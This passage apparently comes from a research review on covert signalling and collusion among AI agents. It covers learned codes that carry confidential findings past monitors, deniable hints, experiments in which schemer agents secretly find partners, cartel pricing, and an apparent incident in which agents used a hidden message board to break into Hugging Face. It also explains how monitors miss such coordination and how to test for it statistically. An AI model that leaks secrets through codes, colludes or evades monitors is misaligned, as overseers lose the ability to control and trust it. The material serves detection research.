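The pairs that stopped getting feedback after round 8 were 53.8% accurate at that point and barely improved afterwards. To check whether the receiver was using the wording, the researchers also swapped in summaries that the sender had chosen for other values. When this changed the sentence, Sol guessed the value that went with the new sentence 74% of the time and the true value only 8% of the time.

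Shared expectations sometimes helped the players from the start. Sol tended to match four sentences about the weather with the numbers 1 to 4 in order, from clear skies to a thunderstorm. A fresh receiver read this code perfectly before any feedback. When the researchers assigned the numbers against that order, the receiver got every one wrong at first, but feedback corrected its errors by round 8. With sentences about an inspection, neither arrangement gave a receiver any clear advantage before play.

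### Updates that the sender wrote itself

A fixed menu of sentences makes a convention easier to find. In a second set of games, the sender worked at a security company and knew which of four connections was malicious. It wrote a customer a one-sentence summary of a public incident report. Dineen and colleagues told the sender to keep its finding confidential and to include only what the report supported. The receiver, at the customer's company, chose one connection to block, and the team scored if that connection was the malicious one. This time the models knew how the scoring worked, and the sender also saw the receiver's choice.

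A monitor read each update before delivery and was told to block anything that disclosed or encoded confidential information. It saw the report and the update but no earlier rounds. Five models each played the sender in ten games of 60 rounds, with Sol as both the receiver and the monitor. The *standard reply* in the table is a single bland sentence that replaced the update regardless of the finding.

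| Sender | Accuracy with its own updates | Accuracy with the standard reply | Accuracy with the receiver's history erased | Updates delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 27.5% | 26.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 20.6% | 26.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 22.5% | 30.0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 21.2% | 20.6% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 25.6% | 30.6% | 10% |

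In the games with Sol as the sender, the researchers also swapped in updates written for a different finding, and the receiver followed the swapped update in all 160 tests. In one game, the updates for two of the findings differed very little, mainly in the wording of the statement that a team was still working on the problem.

The models that failed did so for different reasons. Luna's updates usually reached the receiver but carried nothing it could use. Sonnet's seldom got through, and each blocked update counted as a wrong answer, so its score is below chance. Sol had learned to read Sonnet's choices from the fixed menu, so the low score doesn't show that Sonnet can't take part in such a code. Opus conveyed the finding in three of its ten games. In one of these, a receiver without any history still identified 13 of 16 findings, so a fresh reader could work out the cue.

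The researchers reviewed the final updates from Sol and Terra and found flaws even in some of the successful ones. Some updates made claims the report did not support, and four gave the answer away through a recognisable pattern. Excluding these left 228 of 320 updates. Sol identified the finding in 220 of the 228 with its history, and in 63 without it.

Paraphrasing the updates weakened an established code but did not stop pairs from forming a new one. When another copy of Sol paraphrased the final updates, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%. In three new games with paraphrasing from the start, the pairs still reached 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% accuracy. Paraphrasing also changed the facts in some updates, which is a drawback even where it weakened the code.

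### A meaning that is missing from the message

The receiver without a history was a fresh copy of Sol. It had the same weights as the sender, the same public report and the same update, but no record of what this sender had written before or whether the team had scored. It did about as well as chance. The monitor also lacked that record. A more capable monitor that reads one message at a time would probably do little better, because the wording alone doesn't determine which finding it stands for. The shared history plays the same role as the coin that Simmons's prisoners tossed before their arrest, except that nobody set out to create a secret.

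An observer is better placed when the cue is a focal point. In Shirnin and Kudelya's game, the receiver was a copy of the sender with no history, so another copy that knew about the game could have read the same cues. A copy of the sender is therefore a promising monitor for conventions that depend on shared training, but it is much less useful for conventions that a pair has learned.

Anyone with the right records can also work out a learned convention. With only the latest eight rounds, the receiver still answered 95.6% of the final checks correctly when Sol was the sender. For the fixed-menu games, the researchers wrote a simple program that matched each of Sonnet's sentences with the guess that had most often scored. It reached 61.3%, close to the receiver's 64.7%. A monitor would therefore need past messages, the receiver's choices and their results. If the two agents work for different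 companies, as in the incident task, perhaps nobody has all three.

Someone reading the records later can learn more from a message than the receiver did at the time. Dineen and colleagues worked out each sender's code from its final messages, then used that code to decode its messages from round 4. Their decoding was 9.7 percentage points more accurate than the receiver had been in that round. The sender's wording therefore already varied with the private value before the receiver had learned to read it.

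That pattern fits Scott-Phillips's account, in which communication starts from a cue that one side produces for no purpose. When Sol had no history, it chose the same sentence for the value 0 in 79 of 80 checks, although nothing had rewarded that choice. A sender could perhaps repeat its earlier choices while the receiver does all the learning. The wording would then be a habit that the receiver has learned to use. If scores led the sender to favour wording that the receiver understood, the wording would be a signal. The experiments withheld the scores from both models, so they don't distinguish between these explanations. Withholding them from the sender alone would be a good test.

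### Rewards and the number of states

These games reward the models for signalling, which limits what the results show about ordinary use. The team scores only if the receiver recovers the secret, so the instruction to maximise the score conflicts with the instruction to keep the secret. In many jobs, a partner can succeed without the confidential fact, so success gives no information about it. Without feedback, Sonnet and Sol stayed at exactly 25%. But some real tasks do create this conflict. The incident task is a plausible example, since a customer who blocks the right connection is better off.

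The 98.8% rate is also not typical. In an earlier study with confidential values and different materials, only 2 of 20 games between copies of Sol produced a working code. The researchers developed the incident task from that study. Such a code can form reliably under favourable conditions, but the earlier result suggests that the conditions matter a great deal.

Another objection is that a choice among four states carries only two bits, though this was enough to identify the malicious connection. Learning by trial and error becomes much slower as the number of states grows. When a fixed sender used 64 sentences in an order that Sol did not expect, the receiver's accuracy after 24 rounds was 3.1%. It could not have been much higher, because most of the sentences had not yet appeared.

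Focal points avoid this limit. When the 64 sentences followed a natural order of weather, time of day and height, the receiver was right 93.8% of the time before it had any feedback. Two copies of Sol started at 90.6% with 64 meaningless strings of letters, perhaps because both put them in alphabetical order. A pair can thus share a large code from the first message if the secrets and the cues each have an obvious order. However, Dineen and colleagues told the models in these larger games that they could signal and should coordinate, so a sender told to keep the value confidential might behave differently.

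## Signals that a partner understands and an observer cannot prove

A code like the one Dineen's agents learned stops being secret once the observer works out what each sentence stands for, but a hint can still work after the observer has understood it. Suppose a driver suggests to a police officer that they "take care of it here". The driver hasn't used a code, and an honest officer may know he is being offered a bribe, but he has little evidence to show a court.

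### The veiled bribe

*The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) asks why people hint when a plain request is more efficient and harder to misunderstand. Earlier theories treated conversation as cooperation and explained hints mainly as politeness. The paper argues that hints are also useful when the speaker doesn't know whether the hearer is a partner or an opponent.

In their main example, an officer has stopped a driver for running a red light. Some officers take bribes and others arrest anyone who offers one, and the driver can't tell which kind this one is.

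| What the driver does | Corrupt officer | Honest officer |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Ticket | Ticket |
| Offers a bribe openly | Driver pays the bribe and goes free | Arrest |
| Hints at a bribe | Driver pays the bribe and goes free | Ticket |

Suppose a bribe costs $50, a ticket $200 and an arrest $2,000. If half of all officers are honest, saying nothing costs $200, while an open offer costs $1,025 on average and a hint costs $125 on average. The hint is the cheapest choice for any mix of honest and corrupt officers, because it never costs more than the alternatives with either kind and sometimes costs less.

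This depends on the table's last row, in which the corrupt officer acts on the hint and the honest one doesn't. Let p be the probability that an officer acts on the driver's words, either by taking the bribe or by making an arrest. The more direct the words, the higher p is. If p is the same for both kinds of officer, the model gives the driver an expected cost of

y = c₁ + p[q(c₂ − c₁) − (1 − q)(c₁ − c₀)]

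where q is the share of honest officers and c₀, c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the bribe, the ticket and the arrest. The expression in square brackets doesn't depend on p. If it is positive, any increase in p costs the driver money, so he should say nothing. If it is negative, he should make p as high as possible by offering the bribe openly. The switch comes at q = (c₁ − c₀)/(c₂ − c₀), or about 8% honest officers with the costs above. A hint is never the best choice.

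### Why a shrewd observer may do nothing

Honest officers are presumably as shrewd as corrupt ones, so they should understand the same hints. Pinker and colleagues accept this but argue that an arrest requires more proof than taking a bribe does. Some honest drivers make the same remark innocently, and an officer who arrests one of them risks a failed prosecution and a charge of false arrest. A corrupt officer also has to be careful, because the driver may be part of a sting, but he doesn't have to convince a jury.

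*Rationales for Indirect Speech* (Lee and Pinker, 2010) gives the example of a driver who hints at a bribe to a police officer. A corrupt officer will accept if he is 80% sure he is being offered a bribe, while an honest one will make an arrest only if he is 99% sure. The driver should therefore choose words that leave the officer between 80% and 99% sure.

They also tested whether people expect such a gap. Of the 23 Harvard students they analysed, nearly all expected an open offer to lead to a deal with a corrupt officer and an arrest by an honest one. For three less direct remarks, the students tended to think a corrupt officer was more likely to accept than an honest one was to make an arrest. These answers are evidence of what speakers expect, which the theory uses to explain their choice of words, but they don't show how police officers behave.

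A further survey of 31 students suggests that people prefer hints even when the hints fool nobody. All but one of the students thought that the officer would be 100% certain that an open offer was a bribe. For a thinly veiled offer, the most common answer was 99%. Lee and Pinker argue that this one-point difference matters because both parties have to acknowledge an open offer, but can carry on after a hint as if nothing had happened. A third party who hears about the hint later also has less evidence to go on. Social awkwardness doesn't affect a program that monitors messages, but the people who run it may still have to justify accusations based on its output to others.

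### Two thresholds

Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Who Else Is In?*, turn this idea into a general definition. Let E(m, S) be the strength of the evidence that message m gives of a proposal to act together in the situation S. The situation includes everyone's roles and incentives and the fact that someone is monitoring. The partner cooperates if the evidence reaches the threshold θ_C, and the observer punishes if it reaches θ_D. A message works for the colluders if

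θ_C ≤ E(m, S) < θ_D

The definition covers an observer who understands the hint but can't prove it, as well as one who simply misses it.

If the evidence is expressed as a probability, the consequences of a mistake determine each threshold. In one of the study's games, two agents can try to take points from a third. Each ends with 80 points if both try and 40 if neither does, while an agent that tries alone ends with 30. An agent that expects its partner to try with probability p should therefore try if 80p + 30(1 − p) > 40, or p > 0.2.

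An observer's threshold can be worked out the same way as the rule for asking a user about possible distress, except that here a false alarm is the worse mistake. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one escape, the observer should punish only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Colluders can then safely use any message that conveys a probability between 20% and 91%.

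The observer can close this gap by lowering its threshold, but it will then accuse more innocent senders. Here is an invented set of 10,000 messages:

| Kind of message | From colluders | Innocent | Probability of collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open proposal | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| Strong hint | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Weak hint | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| Ordinary remark | 21 | 9,459 | 0.2% |

At a threshold of 91%, the observer catches 19 of the 200 messages from colluders and makes one false accusation. At 50%, it catches 79 and makes 41 false accusations. At 20%, it punishes every message that a partner would act on. It catches 179 but makes 341 false accusations, so about two in three accusations are false.

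A threshold of 50% may be the worst choice of the three, because colluders can switch to weaker hints. If all the colluders who made open proposals or strong hints switch, 37% of weak hints will be collusive, which is enough for a partner but below the observer's threshold. An observer that keeps punishing open proposals and strong hints will then catch no colluders and still make 41 false accusations.

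Raising the partner's threshold would avoid this problem. If an agent that tried alone ended with 0 points instead of 30, it would need to be more than 50% sure that its partner would also try, and a weak hint would no longer be enough.

### Language models as partner and observer

Kaushik and colleagues tested these thresholds by having language models play the points game, which they adapted from an experiment with people. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, which are older than the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models in Dineen's experiments. The sender could openly propose taking the points, propose leaving them alone, or send a vague remark. An observer saw the message but not what the sender then did, and could deduct up to 35 points from the sender.

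When the sender used the standard vague remark, partners tried to take the points in 90% to 100% of trials. With the same payoffs but no message, they did so in only 40% to 56%. Partners were therefore responding to the proposal conveyed by the remark, not just to the payoffs.

The observers understood the hints too. Each model judged 21 vague remarks and, in its written reasons, identified an attempt at collusion in at least 81% of cases. But the models punished hints less severely than open proposals, which always received the maximum deduction. Claude gave the maximum for 3% of the vague remarks, Gemini for 46% and GPT-5.1 for 51%.

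Claude's usual reason for holding back was that the sender had said nothing explicit, as the theory predicts. Once Gemini recognised the hint, it mostly imposed a penalty at or near the maximum. The gap between the thresholds therefore depends a good deal on which model is the observer. The game's rules did not penalise observers for punishing an innocent sender, so the restraint came from the models themselves, and different instructions might well reduce it.

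The models were worse at writing hints than at understanding them. When they wrote their own messages under observation, Claude made nine indirect proposals in 50 trials, GPT-5.1 made one, and Gemini made none. Over 50 rounds with feedback, Claude's and Gemini's messages became less direct and earned more points. GPT-5.1 gained little because it lost partners about as fast as it avoided punishment when its hints became vaguer.

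### Finding a partner on a shared channel

The sender in the points game knew who its partner was, and so did the models that Motwani tested on hidden messages. Agents that don't know one another must first find out who is willing to collude, and an agent that approaches the wrong one may be reported. The main experiment in *Who Else Is In?* tested whether models could find willing partners in public.

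The researchers put 3, 5 or 7 agents, all copies of one model, on a simulated company channel to discuss a software project. Two of them, called schemers, secretly aimed to identify each other. They knew only that anywhere from none to all of the other agents might share their role. The researchers told the other agents to do their work and report suspicious behaviour. Every agent posted one public message per round, for up to 15 rounds, and could keep private notes. Each schemer could privately name a partner or state that there was none, but only once. A trial succeeded if the two schemers named each other.

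Some schemers also received guidance to signal in ways that suited the task and that they could plausibly deny. The rest had the same aim but no guidance. The table shows the share of trials that succeeded, out of 30 for each combination of model, group size and guidance. If both schemers named another agent at random, they would succeed with probability 1/(N − 1)², where N is the number of agents.

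| Model | Guidance | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 70.0% | 43.3% | 36.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 93.3% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 90.0% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | 43.3% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Random naming | – | 25.0% | 6.3% | 2.8% |

Gemini found a way to do this without guidance. Claude did not, though its results with guidance show that it had the ability. According to its private notes, it often avoided signalling because of the risk of detection. GPT-5.1 mostly waited for the other schemer to reveal itself, which can't work if both wait. Even with guidance, its results with 5 and 7 agents were too close to random naming to show much ability. With 7 agents, it succeeded in one of 30 trials, about what chance would produce.

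"Without guidance" refers only to the method, because the prompt gave the schemers their secret role and aim. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary agents look for accomplices.

Schemers might also succeed partly because they are too quick to take anyone for a partner. The researchers tested this in trials with one schemer and two ordinary colleagues, where the right answer was that there was no partner. Gemini gave that answer in 14 of 30 trials without guidance and 18 of 30 with it. With guidance, Claude was right in 8 trials and GPT-5.1 in 6. Both frequently named an innocent colleague instead.

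This tendency can't explain the high success rates, because a schemer that always names someone still has to name the right agent. But it shows that a schemer's belief is poor evidence that anyone has signalled to it. These schemers read a signal into messages from colleagues who were just doing their work, much as users do with a chatbot's code word. An investigator who found a suspected partner's name in an agent's private notes could easily accuse an innocent agent.

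### How often monitors noticed

Kaushik and colleagues then gave the public messages to nine monitors, one for each combination of the three models and three ways of reading. A monitor read each message by itself, read the messages in order while keeping notes, or read the whole conversation at the end. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of ordinary agents, and counted a success as detected if the monitor flagged at least one of the two schemers.

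When Gemini's schemers had no guidance, the monitors detected between 17% and 45% of their successes. Flagging 5% of all agents at random would catch at least one of the two schemers about 10% of the time, so the lowest detection rate is not far above chance. No ordinary agent reported a schemer in any of the experiments.

Schemers with guidance were easier to catch, at least when they were copies of Gemini. When Gemini was also the monitor and read the whole conversation, it detected 82% of successes with guidance but only 22% without. Claude as the monitor detected 78% and 38%. Part of the reason may be that guided schemers sometimes used arbitrary codes, while those without guidance did not. A test that tells models how to signal could therefore make a monitor look better than it would be against agents that work out their own method.

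When the monitors were told what kind of behaviour to look for, their detection rates for unguided schemers rose to between 27% and 54%. The evidence often built up over several exchanges between two agents, so a filter that scores single messages would miss much of it. But keeping notes or reading everything afterwards did not reliably help the monitors. The 5% limit on false positives is also not especially strict. On a channel with seven ordinary agents and no schemers, it would lead to at least one false accusation about 30% of the time if the errors were independent.

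Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, warn that agents can coordinate in ways that look no different from harmless interaction, even to someone who sees every message. The coordination in these results was not that well hidden, since the monitors did better than chance. But even with access to every message, they failed to detect most of the partnerships.

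### Open messages and tacit collusion

Agents sometimes collude explicitly rather than through hints. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* reports that models from every major developer formed cartels in a simulated market, using an optional chat channel to agree on prices. Their instructions told them to maximise profit but did not mention collusion.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a more serious case, which occurred in July 2026 during the company's internal cybersecurity tests. Agents that were meant to work separately shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An internal team had seen such messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed.

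In *tacit collusion*, the agents don't exchange messages at all and coordinate only through their actions. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a week if both charge a high price, and $6 if they compete. A seller who undercuts the other earns $18 for one week, after which both earn $6 for good. If a dollar next week is worth δ dollars today, keeping the price high pays when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

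which means when δ is at least 2/3. The likely reaction to a price cut keeps both prices high, although neither seller has threatened or promised anything.

Learning programs can reach this outcome without anyone designing them to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises the best-known result, by Calvano and colleagues (2020). Their pricing programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much each action will eventually earn. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price in repeated competition, without communicating.

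*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on language models reached prices above the competitive level on their own, partly because of concern about a price war. Small changes to the prompt's wording affected the outcome. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that two sellers can also collude because both rely on the same pre-trained model.

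*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins in local markets with two sellers rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had simply set better prices, margins should have risen somewhat with one adopter. The same review notes that collusion becomes harder to sustain as the number of firms grows. Differences between sellers can also undermine it, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues for agents that differ in patience. In the example above, a seller with a δ of 0.5 would undercut the other immediately.

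Tacit collusion gives an observer no hint to interpret, but a pricing agent's reasoning trace might reveal its intention. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. They measured whether a model's reasoning reported its intentions accurately and whether it matched the structure of the model's decisions. The most collusive model was open about its intention to cooperate, but its reasoning poorly matched how it set prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level in both kinds of market, so a monitor that checked only whether the reasoning was faithful would have passed it.

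## Telling a signal from repetition by counting

The schemers in Kaushik's experiment often mistook an innocent colleague's remark for a signal. An investigator who notices that a model keeps using an odd word can make the same mistake, because models also repeat words for reasons unrelated to signalling. The number of times a word appears therefore shows very little. It is more useful to know whether its frequency changes with something hidden, and by more than chance would explain.

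### Why models repeat themselves

Training can give a model a verbal habit that nobody intended. In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins more often in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. When use of the words rose again with GPT-5.4, staff found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On those figures, such mentions were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

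The cause was a reward OpenAI used in training to encourage the Nerdy style. Staff compared answers to the same problems with and without creature words, and in 76.2% of datasets the reward tended to favour answers with "goblin" or "gremlin". The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it trained models on text written by earlier models, some of which mentioned goblins. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the habit too.

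By the definitions used here, "goblin" was a cue, because a reader who saw the word could guess that the user had chosen the Nerdy setting and be right about two times in three. ChatGPT produces so much text that this link would be statistically significant. But the word was not a signal, because nobody had rewarded the model for telling readers about its settings.

Models also copy from their context. Once a word has appeared in a conversation, it becomes more likely to appear again, so a single chance use can turn into a dozen. In an extreme case, the most likely continuation of a phrase is the same phrase, and a program that always picks the most probable token will repeat it in a loop until it reaches the length limit. Several of these causes can act on one word, which makes it hard to interpret cases such as the odd repeated words in the reasoning traces of OpenAI's o3 model.

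### Two results from forty replies

Suppose a model works under one of two private instructions, A or B, and an investigator suspects that it uses the word "harbour" to tell a partner which one it has. The investigator collects 20 replies written under each instruction and finds the word in 12 of the A replies and 11 of the B replies. Counts this close give little evidence of a signal, though the A count alone would have looked suspicious.

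To judge the difference, the investigator needs a *null model*, a precise statement of what the data would look like if there were no signal. Here the null model is that the word is equally likely under both instructions, which would make the labels A and B interchangeable. A *permutation test* therefore shuffles the labels among the forty replies many times, each time counting the replies that contain the word and are labelled A. The *p-value* is the share of shuffles in which this count is at least as high as in the real data.

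Here we can calculate p without shuffling. The word appears in 23 replies, an odd number, so exactly one group always has at least 12 of them. The groups are the same size, so that group is A in half of all possible shuffles, and p = 0.5.

Now suppose the word had appeared in 12 of the A replies but 2 of the B replies. There are about 23.2 billion ways to choose which 14 of the forty replies contain the word, and only 25.5 million of them put 12 or more in group A. The p-value is therefore about 0.001.

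| Replies with the word under A | Replies with the word under B | One-sided p | Estimated mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0.5 | 0.002 bits |
| 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0.001 | 0.21 bits |

Two groups of 20 replies seldom contain a word equally often, so chance alone produces an estimate of about 0.018 bits on average. The 0.002 bits in the first row are below that average and so are no evidence of a link.

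The p-values are *one-sided*, meaning they count only shuffles in which the word leans towards A. An investigator who would have taken a lean towards B just as seriously should double them. The chance that a flagged word is a signal also depends on how common signals are. If only one suspected word in 1,000 is a signal, a test with a threshold of 0.001 will flag about one ordinary word for every real signal, so a flagged word has at best an even chance of being a signal, not a 99.9% chance.

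### How the second result can mislead

The test above treats the forty replies as forty separate pieces of evidence. Suppose they come from eight conversations of five replies each, with four conversations under each instruction. The word appears in 5, 5, 2 and 0 replies in the A conversations, and in 2, 0, 0 and 0 in the B conversations. Two conversations supply most of the total, perhaps because the model used the word once in each and then repeated it from its own earlier replies.

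The investigator should therefore shuffle whole conversations. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight conversations get the label A, and in nine of them at least 12 replies in that group contain the word. The p-value rises from 0.001 to 9/70, or 0.13. With eight conversations, even a perfect split could not bring it below 1/70, or 0.014. Longer conversations would not lower this limit, so the investigator needs more conversations.

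How the investigator found the word also matters. If a program tested 5,000 words and each had a one in 1,000 chance of passing by luck, the search would produce about five false finds on average. If the words were independent, the chance of at least one would be above 99%. One remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false find below 5%, each word would need a p-value of 0.00001 or less. With 20 replies in each group, even a word that appeared in 12 A replies and no B replies would just miss this threshold.

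It is usually better to use the search only to find candidate words, then test those words on new conversations. If five words are tested, requiring p = 0.01 for each keeps the chance of a false confirmation below 5%. The investigator must choose the words and the test before looking at the new data. Investigators can also easily undercount what they searched, because the count includes every feature they would have accepted as the signal, such as an emoji, a missing greeting or a short sentence.

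Sometimes the subject calls for the word. When OpenAI looked for other creatures in its training data, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Suppose the suspected word is "frog", with the same 12 and 2 replies. Users asked about garden ponds in 18 of the A conversations and 3 of the B conversations, this time with one reply per conversation:

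| Question | "Frog" under A | "Frog" under B |
|---|---|---|
| About ponds | 12 of 18 | 2 of 3 |
| About something else | 0 of 2 | 0 of 17 |

The word appears in two-thirds of the answers about ponds under each instruction. If the investigator shuffles labels only among answers on the same topic, the p-value is 0.73.

When the model rather than the user chooses the topic, it can signal through that choice, as Motwani's work on paraphrasing showed. Comparing only replies on the same topic would remove that signal. An investigator who can ask the model the same questions under both instructions avoids this problem.

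### A conspiracy produced by the test

These mistakes also happen with real data. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) analysed the logs of the public wiki where agents had helped one another with their tasks. Murtuza paired edits made to the same page within a limited time and counted the pairs that came from two different agents. If agents were responding to one another, there should be more of these mixed pairs than when the agents' names are randomly shuffled.

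The first attempt gave p = 0.0005, apparently strong evidence of coordination, but it would have given this result whatever the agents had done. The program had already thrown out every pair in which both edits came from the same agent, so 100% of the remaining 2,286,667 pairs were mixed, and no shuffle could beat that. The p-value was 1/2,001, the smallest that a test with 2,000 shuffles can give when it counts the real data as one more arrangement. Murtuza caught the error because two totals that should have differed were identical.

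In the corrected analysis, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (88.6%) were mixed. A high share is expected by chance, because there were 606 agents and two names drawn at random would nearly always differ. The real data contained fewer mixed pairs than the shuffled data, mainly because agents tended to make several edits in a row to the same page. This difference was statistically significant, but in the opposite direction from what coordination would produce. Murtuza therefore recommends that analysts test in both directions and report the direction of the result.

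Yet the agents did coordinate. Many of their posts passed on answers or asked other agents for their status, and Murtuza found such language in 4,320 revisions, or 31.6% of the total. An earlier search for general words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33, because the agents used other terms, such as "relay" and "cohort". Edit timing was a poor measure of what the agents were doing, so a test based on it could not rule out coordination.

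### Thresholds set on innocent data

A permutation test can be run only if the tester knows what to shuffle. A monitor that watches many agents for unknown codes can instead learn what innocent behaviour looks like. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, August 2026) proposes such a detector for settings like a procurement platform where agents from competing suppliers submit bids. The platform's operator cannot look inside the suppliers' models, so the detector uses only *traces*, the record of what agents wrote, which tools they used and when.

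The detector's main measure is the mutual information between an agent's output and an outcome, such as who won the contract, over many runs. A separate measure compares the real link between agents and outcomes with the link after shuffling the agents' identities:

z = (g − μ) / σ

Here g is the strength of the real link, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the shuffled ones. The detector also measures unusual wording, timing and tool use, and combines everything into a single score.

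The operator sets the alarm threshold using *control episodes*, runs in which the agents had no reason to collude. To allow false alarms in 1% of innocent episodes, the operator picks the score that 99% of control episodes stay below. Small samples tend to exaggerate mutual information, but the threshold accounts for this because the control scores contain the same exaggeration. A stricter limit of 0.1% requires about 1,000 control episodes, because a smaller set contains too few scores that rare to set the threshold reliably.

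The limit is valid only while innocent behaviour stays the same. An alarm for creature words set before GPT-5.1 launched would have gone off far too often afterwards.

Ghanem states that the numbers in the paper's result tables are placeholders. They illustrate what the results might look like and come from no experiment, so they are not evidence that the detector works. The proposal builds on an earlier detector, *Audit the Whisper*, which also uses traces and mutual information. According to Ghanem, that detector adapts only within a fixed family of codes, and its tests did not involve agents with tools.

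*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) tests a monitor with more access, which reads the models' internal states and links them to what the agents do in a simulated auction. When every agent ran on the same model, the monitor gave a random collusive case a higher score than a random innocent one 99.3% of the time. With a mix of models, the figure was 85.4%. These figures measure how well the monitor ranks cases, so they don't show how many false alarms it would raise at a particular threshold. An operator also could not use this method on agents whose internal states belong to another company.

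### Suspicious talk and actual advantage

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured collusion in both the words and actions of agents working together on tasks such as dividing up software jobs. In one experiment, they gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without hinting that the agents should collude. A control group had only the public channel. They ran both versions with 19 models, using the same ten starting conditions for each.

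Another model read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. The private channel raised this score by 0.51 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The researchers also measured the pair's advantage, meaning how much closer its members came to their own best possible results than the other agents came to theirs. The advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment did not detect an effect on the agents' results.

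The paper also reports that the advantage rose in 57.89% of models, which is 11 of 19. If each model's result were a coin toss, the advantage would rise in 11 or more models about a third of the time. The percentage therefore adds no real evidence that private channels lead to collusive actions.

The rise in the collusion score is more convincing as evidence of a change in how the agents talked, but it may not reflect collusion, because a private channel also gives two agents more room to talk. In one quoted private message, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests avoiding duplicates, which a good colleague would also do. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

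They then tested GPT-4.1 mini with 50 starting conditions, because its advantage had looked large in the first experiment. The advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. They call this result exploratory because they chose the model after seeing its score. If the 50 conditions included the original ten, the larger sample may still contain some of the luck that made the model stand out. A new run without those ten would be a cleaner test.

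### Structure without a code

A monitor might also look for text that is less random than it should be. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) show that such text can be highly regular without forming a code that anyone can read. They had pairs of agents play four simple games in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. Before choosing, each agent sent ten numbers of up to three digits to the other. Nobody told the agents what the numbers should mean. They used GPT-4o and three other models, none of them current.

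The messages were far from random. In each game, the five most common numbers made up between 65% and 100% of a model's messages, and the most common one was usually a payoff from the game. For example, in a game where both players earned 5 if they cooperated, 65% of GPT-4o's numbers were 5s. When the same agents played ten rounds, their choice of numbers generally narrowed further. Some of that narrowing may be copying, because the agents could see their earlier messages.

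These patterns are easy to mistake for a language. In one game, mutual cooperation earned each player 4 points, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 3. In 18 of 50 games between a cooperative and a selfish agent, the cooperative agent sent ten 4s and the selfish agent replied with ten 3s. The cooperative agent then cooperated in nine of those games and defected in the other nine, so its 4s gave no information about what it would do, even though the exchange looks like an offer to cooperate and a refusal.

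Buscemi and colleagues also tested whether the numbers affected the agent that received them. For each combination of model, game and personalities, they calculated the mutual information between the most common number in a message and the receiver's choice. They compared this with values calculated after moving whole sequences of messages from one game to another, which preserved the repetition within each sequence. In games with a single round, they found a significant link in 21 of 60 combinations. When a program supplied random numbers instead, they found none in 53. At the 5% level they used, chance would produce about three links in a set of that size.

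The agents therefore reacted to the numbers. However, when the researchers asked them only to produce random numbers, without mentioning a message, they still found a link in 23 of 57 combinations, so the numbers may have been cues rather than signals. In games with ten rounds, links were more common when the agents had been asked to send a message (29 of 69 combinations) than when they had not (12 of 63). The request may have mattered more once the agents had a shared history.

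Buscemi and colleagues describe their finding as a statistical dependence, not a decipherable code. To show a code, someone would have to work out what the numbers meant from some of the games and then use those meanings to predict choices in others. However, a monitor that looks only for regularity would miss a well-encrypted message.

### Hidden messages in Shakespeare

People claimed to find hidden messages in texts long before language models existed, and the disputes produced useful rules. One dispute was over the theory that Francis Bacon wrote Shakespeare's plays and hid his name in them. William and Elizebeth Friedman, two leading American codebreakers, examined the evidence in *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined* (1957). They accepted a solution only if the hidden text made sense and anyone who followed the rules would get that text and no other, and no claim met both conditions.

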